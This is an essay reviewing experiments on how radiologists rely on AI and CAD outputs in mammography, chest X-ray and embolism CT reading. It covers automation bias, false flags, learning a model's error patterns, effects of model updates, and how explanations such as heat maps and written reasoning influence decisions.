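The trial included too few unmarked cancers to measure their effect, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, and nine of those had no prompt anywhere on the mammogram. Twenty readers from the original trial read the set with CAD and found only 52% of the cancers.

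That was surprisingly low, and the researchers wondered whether the cancers were too hard to detect. They gave the same mammograms, without CAD, to 19 other readers with similar experience. They also removed six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. On the remaining 24, average sensitivity was 61% for readers with CAD and 73% for readers without it.

| Type of case | Wrong decisions with CAD | Wrong decisions without CAD |
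|---|---|---|
| Cancer, no prompt | 67% | 46% |
| Cancer, prompts only in the wrong place | 45% | 33% |
| Cancer, correct prompt | 19% | 10% |
| Healthy, no prompt | 6% | 12% |
| Healthy, false prompt | 8% | 13% |

The gap between readers with and without CAD was largest, at 21 percentage points, on cancers without a prompt. But readers with CAD also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped them, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than their access to CAD. Readers with CAD had 2.4 times the odds of missing an unmarked cancer and 2.1 times the odds of missing a correctly marked one, so most of the gap might be unrelated to missing prompts.

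The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women, and a group that was simply more reluctant to recall anyone would produce much the same results. However, the difference on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, so the groups may have been more alike than that difference suggests. The original trial, in which the same people read with and without prompts, is better evidence that readers treated a missing prompt as a sign of health. The follow-up suggests that this could lead to many missed cancers, but it gives a poor estimate of the number.

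### The same readers, with and without AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided unequal groups by having the same people read every case twice. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI program that marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

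The researchers chose cases on which the program was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women. Of the 14 cancers the program missed, a typical reader found about ten without AI and five or six with it, as median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

By contrast, readers wrongly recalled fewer of the 14 falsely flagged healthy women with the program's flags than without them. Median specificity for these women rose from 21% to 39%.

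A false flag can apparently make readers less suspicious, and one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on a healthy woman's mammogram when they read it alone, but only two did with AI. The program had placed three marks on it, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. A reader already worried about a spot may have found a score of 35% reassuring. If so, a low-scored flag affects her more like a missing mark than a warning.

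The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women between the two rounds. All of them read without AI first, so the study's design doesn't separate the program's influence from the effects of practice or a change in their standards. More reluctance would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as in the CAD follow-up, but only a large shift could account for a drop of 32 percentage points.

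The radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), wrote that readers showed automation bias when the program missed a cancer but used good judgement about its false flags. Still, a typical reader using AI recalled 61% of the healthy women it falsely flagged.

### False flags that did mislead

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues found that false positives could also do harm. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, an "AI" result of "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud.

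One of the researchers, not an AI, had chosen the results, which included four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal. The radiologists were told that each program scored above 0.85 on a standard accuracy measure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which was true of the invented results. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis excluded one who had doubted the cover story.

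In one of the three AI sessions, "keep", the radiologists believed the result would stay in the patient's file. In "delete", they believed it would not be saved. "Keep with box" was the same as "keep", except that a box surrounded the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal.

| Session | Missed cancers labelled normal | Wrong follow-up of healthy patients labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
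| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Keep | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Delete | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Keep with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed the four cancers when they read alone, so these tumours were easy enough to see. Yet they passed them as healthy a third of the time when the model labelled them "Normal" and the label would stay on file. They also followed the model's false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that visible errors are easy to dismiss.

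The radiologists ordered needless scans slightly less often when they believed the AI result would be deleted rather than kept (80.5% against 86.0%). This suggests that they thought about how a disagreement with the AI would look later. Bernstein and colleagues presume that agreeing with a recorded result seems legally safer. Misses also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment could not reproduce real legal risk, so the effect might be larger in a hospital.

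Misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, even though the missed cancers were labeled "Normal" and so had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images left the radiologists with more attention to spare. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Boxes had no significant effect on false alarms.

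The sample is also small, with five radiologists judging four mislabelled cancers, or 20 decisions per session. The study is good evidence that wrong results can sway radiologists in both directions, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect precisely.

A larger online experiment found the same two-way influence. For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues recruited 92 radiologists, most from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each scored both breasts on 15 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast looks. They could click to see an AI suggestion for each breast, which the researchers had again made up. Of the 30 suggestions, four were too high and four too low.

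The radiologists gave the correct score 78% of the time when the model's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to err in the same direction as the model when it understated suspicion than when it overstated it. When the suggested score was too low, 73% of their own scores were also too low, and when it was too high, 58% were also too high.

Radiologists also seem to have thought longer before accepting a suggestion that was too high. When they consulted such a suggestion and scored too high themselves, they spent an average of 113 seconds on the mammogram. When they consulted a suggestion that was too low and scored too low themselves, they spent an average of 75 seconds, close to the 79-second average for all mammograms.

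However, nobody scored the same breasts in a separate session without AI, so the breasts with low suggestions may just have been harder to score. Most of the wrong suggestions were off by only one point, which is a much milder error than missing a tumour. The participants were less practised than British screening readers, since more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

### Why did false flags mislead only some readers?

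In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes on suspected nodules, then read them again at least two weeks later without boxes. The researchers had put false boxes on 12 healthy images and left 12 nodules with no box.

All three radiologists wrongly reported nodules on more of the healthy images when there was a false box. The increase was one image for one radiologist, two for another and five for the third. The third was also the only one who did worse on the unmarked nodules, finding eight of the 12 when no boxes were shown but only two when boxes appeared elsewhere in the session. This radiologist agreed with the boxes on 95% of all images and read much faster than the other two.

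The table compares error rates across the experiments in which radiologists also read the same cases unaided. The figures for Matsumoto and colleagues combine the results of the three radiologists.

| Experiment | Errors on falsely flagged healthy patients, without → with software | Errors on cancers or nodules the software missed, without → with software |
|---|---|---|
| CAD trial (Alberdi and colleagues) | 19% → 20% | 57% → 59% |
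| CAD follow-up (Alberdi and colleagues), different readers | 13% → 8% | 46% → 67% (no prompt) |
| Taib and colleagues, medians | 79% → 61% | 29% → 61% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, "keep" | 51% → 86% | 3% → 33% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 14% → 36% | 44% → 53% |

In every experiment, radiologists made more errors on cases where the model missed disease, though the increase was slight in the CAD trial and came from a single radiologist in Matsumoto's experiment. On cases where the model flagged disease that wasn't there, radiologists' errors rose sharply in the two chest X-ray experiments. In the three mammography experiments, these errors rose by about one percentage point in the CAD trial and fell in the other two.

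Part of the reason may be how the false flags were chosen. In the mammography experiments they came from real software, which often marks things that few radiologists would mistake for cancer. In the chest experiments researchers chose where to put the errors, and Matsumoto's team deliberately put boxes on structures that people commonly mistake for nodules, such as overlapping ribs. Radiologists can easily explain away a mark on coarse calcium, but a structure that resembles a nodule may look suspicious to them.

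This can't explain Taib's result. His readers had recalled 79% of the falsely flagged women when they read alone, so those mammograms must have shown something suspicious. The form of the output seems more important in his study. Lunit's score could be low enough to reassure a worried reader, whereas Bernstein's radiologists saw only "Abnormal" or "Normal". The lack of a marked location was probably a minor factor. Without a box, radiologists had no particular spot to examine and rule out, but adding one changed little.

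The consequences of following a false flag also differed. Bernstein's radiologists believed that every patient was a smoker aged 55 to 75 and had to decide whether to order a CT scan, which many radiologists would do on slight suspicion. British screening readers know that recalling a woman means further tests and worry for her, and that they can't recall everyone with a mark. In the CAD trial, most healthy women had at least one false prompt, so recalling every marked case would have meant recalling nearly everyone.

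In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked the marks of a first reader, which was sometimes a program and sometimes a colleague. For both types of first reader combined, they reversed 193 of 394 false flags (49%) and corrected 20 of 52 misses (38%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few misses it could be due to chance. These radiologists were specifically assigned to check someone else's reading, which may have made them search harder for what the first reader had overlooked.

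### Less searching or false reassurance?

When the software misses a cancer, a radiologist might miss it too because she searched the image less thoroughly, in which case there is no disagreement to resolve. She might also see the cancer, feel unsure, and decide that it is harmless because the software did not mark it. She then resolves the disagreement by explaining away her own suspicion instead of the software's output.

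Alberdi and colleagues thought reassurance was a more plausible explanation for their results than reduced attention. Some mammogram readers had told observers that a missing prompt reassured them, and the researchers found no evidence in their data that readers had paid less attention. But the counts of right and wrong decisions can't show which explanation is correct. For example, readers with CAD recalled fewer of the healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts. They may have noticed a doubtful spot and felt reassured, or they may have looked less closely and not noticed it.

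Eye tracking can provide better evidence. Taib and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On cancers that the program missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall reports that the researchers interpreted this as readers searching less hard and therefore missing lesions. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, also uses the eye-tracking data to explain the fall in sensitivity.

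The change, less than one fixation fewer in a 25-second reading, seems too small to support such a strong conclusion. An average rate also doesn't show where the readers looked. If they never looked at the tumour, they searched too little, but if they looked at it for as long as before and still didn't call the woman back, reassurance would be the better explanation.

In the same data, the change was similarly slight for healthy women who were falsely flagged, with the average fixation shortening from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie attributes these figures to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives them for the false flags.) The researchers describe this as a "quicker, more superficial review" of false prompts. It did not hurt accuracy on these women, but a reader who gets used to reviewing marks quickly could also dismiss a correct one.

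AI marks can lead radiologists to search either more or less of an image. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists for *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). According to Matsumoto and colleagues, these radiologists looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast when they used AI, although their accuracy improved. In Matsumoto's own experiment, when the boxes were correct, the radiologists' gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, and they spent nearly five seconds longer on each image.

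So a flag in one place doesn't always make radiologists neglect the rest of the image. But Matsumoto's team analysed eye movements only on images where a box correctly marked a nodule, and radiologists who see no box may behave differently. In Taib's study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, though images with many marks may contain more to look at.

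Having radiologists read the films before they see the software's output could help separate the two explanations. If a radiologist has already finished her search and recorded every suspicious spot, the output can't shorten that search, but a missing mark might still persuade her to dismiss one of those spots. The Scottish radiologists who used PROMAM had instructions to examine the films first, and some still described the absence of a prompt as reassuring. Reassurance therefore probably accounts for some of the missed cancers, even if reduced searching accounts for others.

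### How much should a missing mark reassure?

The absence of a mark should lower a radiologist's suspicion, by an amount that depends mainly on the software's sensitivity.

Take the German hospital's stroke program, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 92.5% (the middle of the reported range), and suppose that a radiologist looks at a scan and puts the chance of damage at 20%. Of 1,000 scans like this one, 200 show damage, and the program leaves 100 of those unmarked. It also leaves 740 of the 800 undamaged scans unmarked. The chance of damage on an unmarked scan is therefore 100 in 840, or about 12%. In terms of odds:

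*odds of damage given no mark = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.25 × 0.5 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 0.135*

Without a mark, the radiologist's suspicion of damage should fall from 20% to 12%. If she normally investigates anything above 10%, she should still investigate. A mark would have raised her suspicion to 62.5%, because 100 of the 160 marked scans show damage.

With a sensitivity of 90%, the program would leave only 20 damaged scans unmarked, and the chance of damage on an unmarked scan would be 2.6%. Whether a blank result justifies dropping a suspicion can therefore depend on the program's sensitivity.

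The program's sensitivity may also be lower than its overall figure on the scans where she wants reassurance. In the CAD trial, the tool correctly marked 86% of the cancers in the decisions that unaided readers got right, but only 42% in the decisions they got wrong. If the stroke program's sensitivity fell to 30% on the scans that radiologists found difficult, the chance of damage on an unmarked scan would be 16%, only slightly less than the 20% she started with.

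Alberdi and colleagues doubted that readers could or should obey an instruction to disregard missing prompts. They suggested giving readers a rule of thumb for how much weight to put on a missing prompt. They also proposed mixing a few fictitious cases with wrong output into the normal workload, often enough to remind readers of the errors the tool could make.

Ordinary screening provides few such reminders. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, the tool raises 497 false flags and misses six cancers, so a radiologist can practise on about 83 false flags for every missed cancer. If she treated every unmarked mammogram as healthy, she would be wrong about only six of 9,449 women. Cancer was far more common in the experiments, and its rarity in the clinic may itself make readers less likely to find it. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss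 what they are searching for more often when it is rare.

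## How does reliance change as radiologists get used to a model?

Most experiments on wrong outputs last a few reading sessions, but a radiologist may work with the same program for years and see it make many mistakes. She might give up on it, as some of the German radiologists did with their stroke program, or learn where it goes wrong and keep relying on it elsewhere.

### Confining a mistake to one kind of case

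People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants used data on business-school applicants to forecast how well each had done on the course. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model beside the true results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

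Participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who hadn't, although it outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. In two of the studies, which involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing a person make these larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose that person's forecasts.

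These participants could not overrule the model on one kind of case and rely on it for the rest. In the business-school studies they had to pick one forecaster for all ten forecasts that counted, and in the airline studies they bet on a single state. Radiologists can be selective because they decide about each output separately. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Overriding a program on one kind of scan gives a radiologist similar control, though none of those experiments involved reading scans.

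Confining an error can also make her more accurate. Suppose a model is right in 60% of a known fifth of cases, such as breasts with surgical scars, and in 97.5% of the rest. That makes 90% overall. A radiologist who is 90% accurate on every kind of case overrides the model on the known fifth and accepts it elsewhere:

*team accuracy = 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.96*

If the radiologist abandoned the model or accepted everything it produced, she would be right in only 90% of cases. Applying her rule to another fifth of cases would lower the team's accuracy to 94.5%.

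### A record of lung scans

Radiologists at a large US academic health system rejected far fewer of an AI tool's positive outputs after the first year. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung. The finding comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which uses records of 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Eight hospital sites adopted the tool between August 2019 and July 2022, and the researchers had its output for 53,880 of the scans.

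When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map on the key image. But the typical radiologist already had almost every scan open when the alert arrived, so the tool worked more as a second opinion than as triage.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative outputs and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative outputs more readily. But the published percentages imply that radiologists rejected almost as many negative outputs (about 850) as positive ones (about 940). The agreement rates differ so much because the tool gave about eight negative outputs for every positive one.

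In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of positive outputs. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of negative outputs throughout.

Individual radiologists still differed a great deal. Women accepted 88% of positive outputs and men 82%, while years of experience made no clear difference. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the key image in an alert. Those who hovered on about 25% of alerts accepted 91% of positive outputs, while the quarter of radiologists who hovered least (8% of alerts) and the quarter who hovered most (45%) both accepted about 81%.

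Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts, while the second checked them and found reasons to reject some. But hovering is only a rough sign of checking, because a radiologist can examine the scan itself without hovering over the preview.

### Who was right about the clots?

The researchers took the radiologist's diagnosis from the written report and had no independent ground truth, so they could count disagreements but not errors. Their nearest substitute was a second scan within 30 days, which 1,375 of 35,896 patients had. Their percentages and test statistics imply that the radiologist had rejected a positive output from the model for only 26 of these patients.

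On the second scan, the radiologist and the tool agreed that 17 of the 26 patients had no clot and that eight had one. Only the radiologist reported a clot in the remaining patient. The radiologists may have missed the eight clots on the first scan, or the clots may have formed later.

In another 48 patients with a second scan, the radiologist had originally reported a clot that the tool had not flagged. In 26 of them, neither the radiologist nor the tool found a clot on the second scan. This is poor evidence that the first diagnoses were wrong, because clots can disappear after treatment. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of second scans.

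The death rates are also inconclusive. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the tool arrived, but their figures show that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would readily explain. The later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the rise is not good evidence against the tool.

### Why did radiologists reject fewer flags?

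Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the tool was usually right, or they may have begun to defer to it without good reason. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations and add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the tool to reduce missed diagnoses and legal risk.

In all of these accounts, radiologists accept flags they would once have rejected, so they should have reported more clots. The tool flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans. If that rate was constant, radiologists accepted about 75 flags per 1,000 scans in the first year and 94 later. Unless they reported fewer clots elsewhere, their total should have risen by about 19 per 1,000. They reported 101 clots per 1,000 scans before the tool arrived and 103 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

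A better model would fit these figures more easily. Suppose radiologists confirmed 90 flags per 1,000 scans in both years. If the tool raised 129 flags in the first year and 102 in the second, the rejection rate would fall from 30% to 12% even if no radiologist changed her behaviour. The researchers say that the interface improved and the core functionality stayed consistent, but this does not rule out a retrained model or a new threshold. Their published figures do not show how many flags the tool raised each year.

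The measured change in case mix explains very little of the fall in rejections. Emergency scans rose from 56% to 75% of the total, but radiologists rejected 15.9% of positive outputs on emergency scans and 17.2% on others. Rejections also fell among emergency scans alone.

Part of the fall could be due to two new hospitals that joined in November 2020, because the yearly rates are simple averages across hospitals. But if the four hospitals from the first year had stayed at 30% and the two new ones had rejected nothing, the average would still have been 20%.

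The quarter of radiologists who read the most scans with the tool rejected 16.3% of its flags, and the quarter who read the fewest rejected 15.9%. This suggests that practice with the tool did not make radiologists reject fewer flags, but the evidence is weak because the second group read only 300 scans in total and so saw roughly 30 flags.

Small numbers also make it hard to interpret the rejection rate at the 95th percentile of radiologists, which fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later recovered their independence. But a radiologist who sees two flags and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%, so a few people with very few flags could produce much of the later rise.

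Changes in the model deserve at least as much weight as changes in the radiologists when explaining a shift in reliance. To tell whether radiologists were learning or deferring to the model, researchers would also need to know which of the rejected flags marked real clots.

### Learning where a model fails

In an experiment, researchers can decide where a model fails and tell people immediately whether it was right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game in which a simulated assistant called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, players could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or they could get the correct answer and earn nothing.

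The players could not learn to recognise a defect, because the researchers had assigned the defects at random. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong. One player's Marvin was always wrong about small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on those but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. It took the player about 45 rounds and several more losses to realise that colour was irrelevant.

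Players learned simple patterns, such as "red and square", more easily than patterns with two alternatives, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also improved with practice when Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fit the pattern, even if it got some of those objects right. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed near 50%.

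That last result may exaggerate how hard such patterns are to learn. With a 15% chance of a 16-cent loss, accepting Marvin's answer outside the pattern earned only 1 cent on average, so players had little reason to take the risk. But the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably made learning look easier than it was.

The error patterns radiologists talk about are seldom as clear-cut as "small circles". A mammography program that often misreads scars will also make some mistakes on breasts without scars. Radiologists also rarely find out the correct answer after each case, and Marvin's players needed many answers to learn even a simple rule.

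### When an update moves the errors

A radiologist who has learned an error pattern can lose accuracy when the developer improves the model. Suppose an update raises the model in the earlier example from 90% to 93% overall. It is now right in 95% of the known fifth, but in only 92.5% of the other cases. If she keeps her old rule:

*team accuracy = 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.925 = 0.92*

The model's accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but the team's has fallen by four. The radiologist would now do better to accept every output, since she would then be right in 93% of cases. Her outdated rule therefore accounts for only one of the four lost points. The team lost the other three because the model's errors are no longer concentrated in cases she can recognise. She could regain those points only by finding a new pattern in the errors.

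She might notice part of the change without learning any outcomes, because she would disagree with the model less often. On a yes-or-no question, if her mistakes and the model's were unrelated, her disagreements would fall from 42% of the known fifth with the old version to 14% with the new one. The share of disagreements in which she was right would fall from 86% to 32%. In the other four fifths, the wrong outputs she accepts would rise from 2% to 6% of all her cases, and her rule would give her no reason to check them.

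In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the same research team used the game to test how updates to Marvin affected players. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved. Their scores stabilised again as they learned the new pattern, but they still found out the correct answer after every round.

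Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

*compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right*

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. In the radiologist example, new errors outside the known fifth make up at least 4% of all cases, so the score is at most 0.96 (86 ÷ 90). Even with a score that high, the team can lose four percentage points, because its loss depends on whether the new errors fall where she has stopped checking.

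The researchers also retrained models that predicted reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, increasing the training data from 200 examples to 5,000. All the models improved, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Updates to commercial imaging software may be less disruptive, since their developers start with much more data. The embolism tool, for example, was trained on over 15,000 scans.

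Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new version during training for mistakes on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one could make the model less accurate.

A more recent experiment suggests that people adjust only partly when a model suddenly gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that participants' performance fell sharply after researchers lowered the quality of the AI's advice partway through a task, then partly recovered. Users may have less reason to suspect an improved model with new weaknesses than one that has suddenly gotten worse.

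The same work includes a dermatology task for professionals, who accepted correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had first got wrong. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for non-experts in an art task. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a specialist who makes little use of a model benefits less from it and is also harmed less when an update changes which cases it gets wrong.

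### Models that draft reports

Generative models can draft the whole radiology report. The radiologist then has to correct statements instead of accepting or rejecting a mark, and the draft may omit a finding or describe one that isn't there. She could still learn an error pattern if the model failed repeatedly on the same kind of scan.

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently general-purpose chatbots read images. In August 2025, they gave five chatbots the same 50 difficult images three times and asked for a one-line diagnosis of each. The scores were substantially consistent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, moderately consistent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, and poorly consistent for Claude Opus 4.1. By contrast, the stroke program e-ASPECTS had given identical results when researchers ran the same scans twice.

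Consistent scores do not mean consistent mistakes. Two different wrong diagnoses of the same image both scored zero, so they counted as agreement. A radiologist might therefore learn that a chatbot struggles with a certain kind of image without being able to predict which mistake it will make. (The result for Claude Opus 4.1 is hard to interpret, because the model averaged only 1% accuracy and there was very little variation to measure.)

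Even simple patterns, such as whether GPT-5 does better on MRI than on CT scans, were uncertain. It scored 45% on MRI and 22% on CT, but with only 13 MRI and 24 CT images the margins of error overlap. Datta and colleagues also classified the mistakes in the chatbots' reasoning. A radiologist could use these categories to decide what to look for in a draft, but to predict an error she would also have to know which scans tend to cause it.

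These accuracy figures are a poor guide to current drafting tools. The models are more than a year old, the cases were deliberately hard, and the models weren't asked to write full reports. The best chatbot scored 30% and board-certified radiologists scored 83%, so a radiologist would have had little reason to rely on any of the chatbots for such cases.

The kind of error a generative model makes may also affect people's reactions less than one would expect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants make diagrams with a model set to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easy or hard tasks. Participants used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. This gives little support to the idea that errors on easy tasks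 are especially damaging to trust, though a bad diagram is much less serious than a missed tumour.

The experiment did not test whether participants could learn where the model failed, which Anthis and colleagues leave to future work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on how people form mental models of AI systems, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. The results with Marvin give some reason to doubt that participants could learn where a model fails, since players struggled once errors also occurred outside the pattern.

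Users of general-purpose chatbots may also have little time to learn where one model fails before another replaces it. Datta and colleagues tested o3 on 4 August 2025 and the newer GPT-5 on 12 August. A radiologist who had worked out where o3 failed would have had to check whether GPT-5 had any of the same weaknesses.

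## What helps radiologists test their reasons for rejecting an output?

A radiologist can test a reason for rejecting an output by checking it against other evidence about the patient. Her department can also test it by finding out what happened to earlier patients whose flags radiologists rejected for the same reason. Developers have mostly tried to help with the first test by adding an explanation to the output, and experiments on these explanations have had conflicting results. The second test is up to hospitals, and most of the measures for it are still proposals.

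### Boxes and example images

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) makes the usual argument for explanations, that clinicians who don't understand the reason for a prediction may miss errors, particularly when the prediction conflicts with their own intuition. For example, a heat map centred on a nipple would support a radiologist's suspicion that the software had mistaken it for a lung nodule.

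A good explanation should make a radiologist more likely to accept correct outputs and more likely to reject wrong ones. If it only makes her agree more often, it will help when the software is right but also lead her to accept more of its errors.

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. The advice was wrong for two of the eight. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that supported the advice. The others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the tool compared images with such examples.

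When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example images. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was only 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since no group saw advice without an explanation, the experiment can't show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

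Physicians also sided with the advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct. The boxes seem to have persuaded people more than they helped them check. Taken at face value, the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 2.5 when it was wrong, so they would still improve average accuracy as long as the tool was right more than a quarter of the time. But an explanation that is equally persuasive in both cases doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to reject a particular flag.

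### Heat maps

A simulation led by the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, had more encouraging results. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read first alone, then with a program's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS without telling the radiologists.

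According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the readers followed 36% of the shifted recommendations they saw before making a decision, but 18% when they also had heat maps. When they saw the recommendation after their own first reading, they abandoned a correct reading for it in 34% of cases without heat maps and 17% with them.

The benefit is smaller in the researchers' statistical model, where the odds ratio for the first comparison is 0.56. That would lower 36% to about 24%, not 18%. The radiologists also saw the heat maps last, on their third reading of each mammogram and after one round of faulty recommendations, which may have made them more careful.

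The errors also differed from those a real program makes. The researchers altered the program's recommendations, and unless they altered the heat maps to match, the maps still showed the basis for the original recommendations. If the program had found nothing suspicious in a breast and the researchers raised the rating, a faint heat map with no clear centre would have given the radiologist a good reason to doubt the new rating. But if a real program mistakes a scar for a tumour, the heat map will probably be centred on the scar and look quite convincing.

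The two least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the shifted recommendations at first and 20% with heat maps. The two most experienced followed 30% at first and still went wrong in about one case in six with heat maps. With only two people in each group, these figures are weak evidence about experience in general.

### Written reasoning

Language models can also give reasons in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Of these three, one group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw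 step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. (The abstract gives the figure as 12.2%, but it is a difference in points.) That gain combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. They were right 7.2 points more often than radiologists who saw only a diagnosis, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

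Some of those 7.2 points came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The radiologists usually followed correct advice, so the extra correct case could account for roughly 1 to 4.5 points, depending on how many of them would have got it right without the advice.

Spitzer and colleagues also compared the groups only on cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, and found that the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this excludes cases where the model's support made more of a difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning.

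The table shows how often the radiologists' final diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, it counts only the first of the five diagnoses.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 right, explanation correct | GPT-4 right, explanation flawed | GPT-4 wrong, explanation flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only, or nearly so | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

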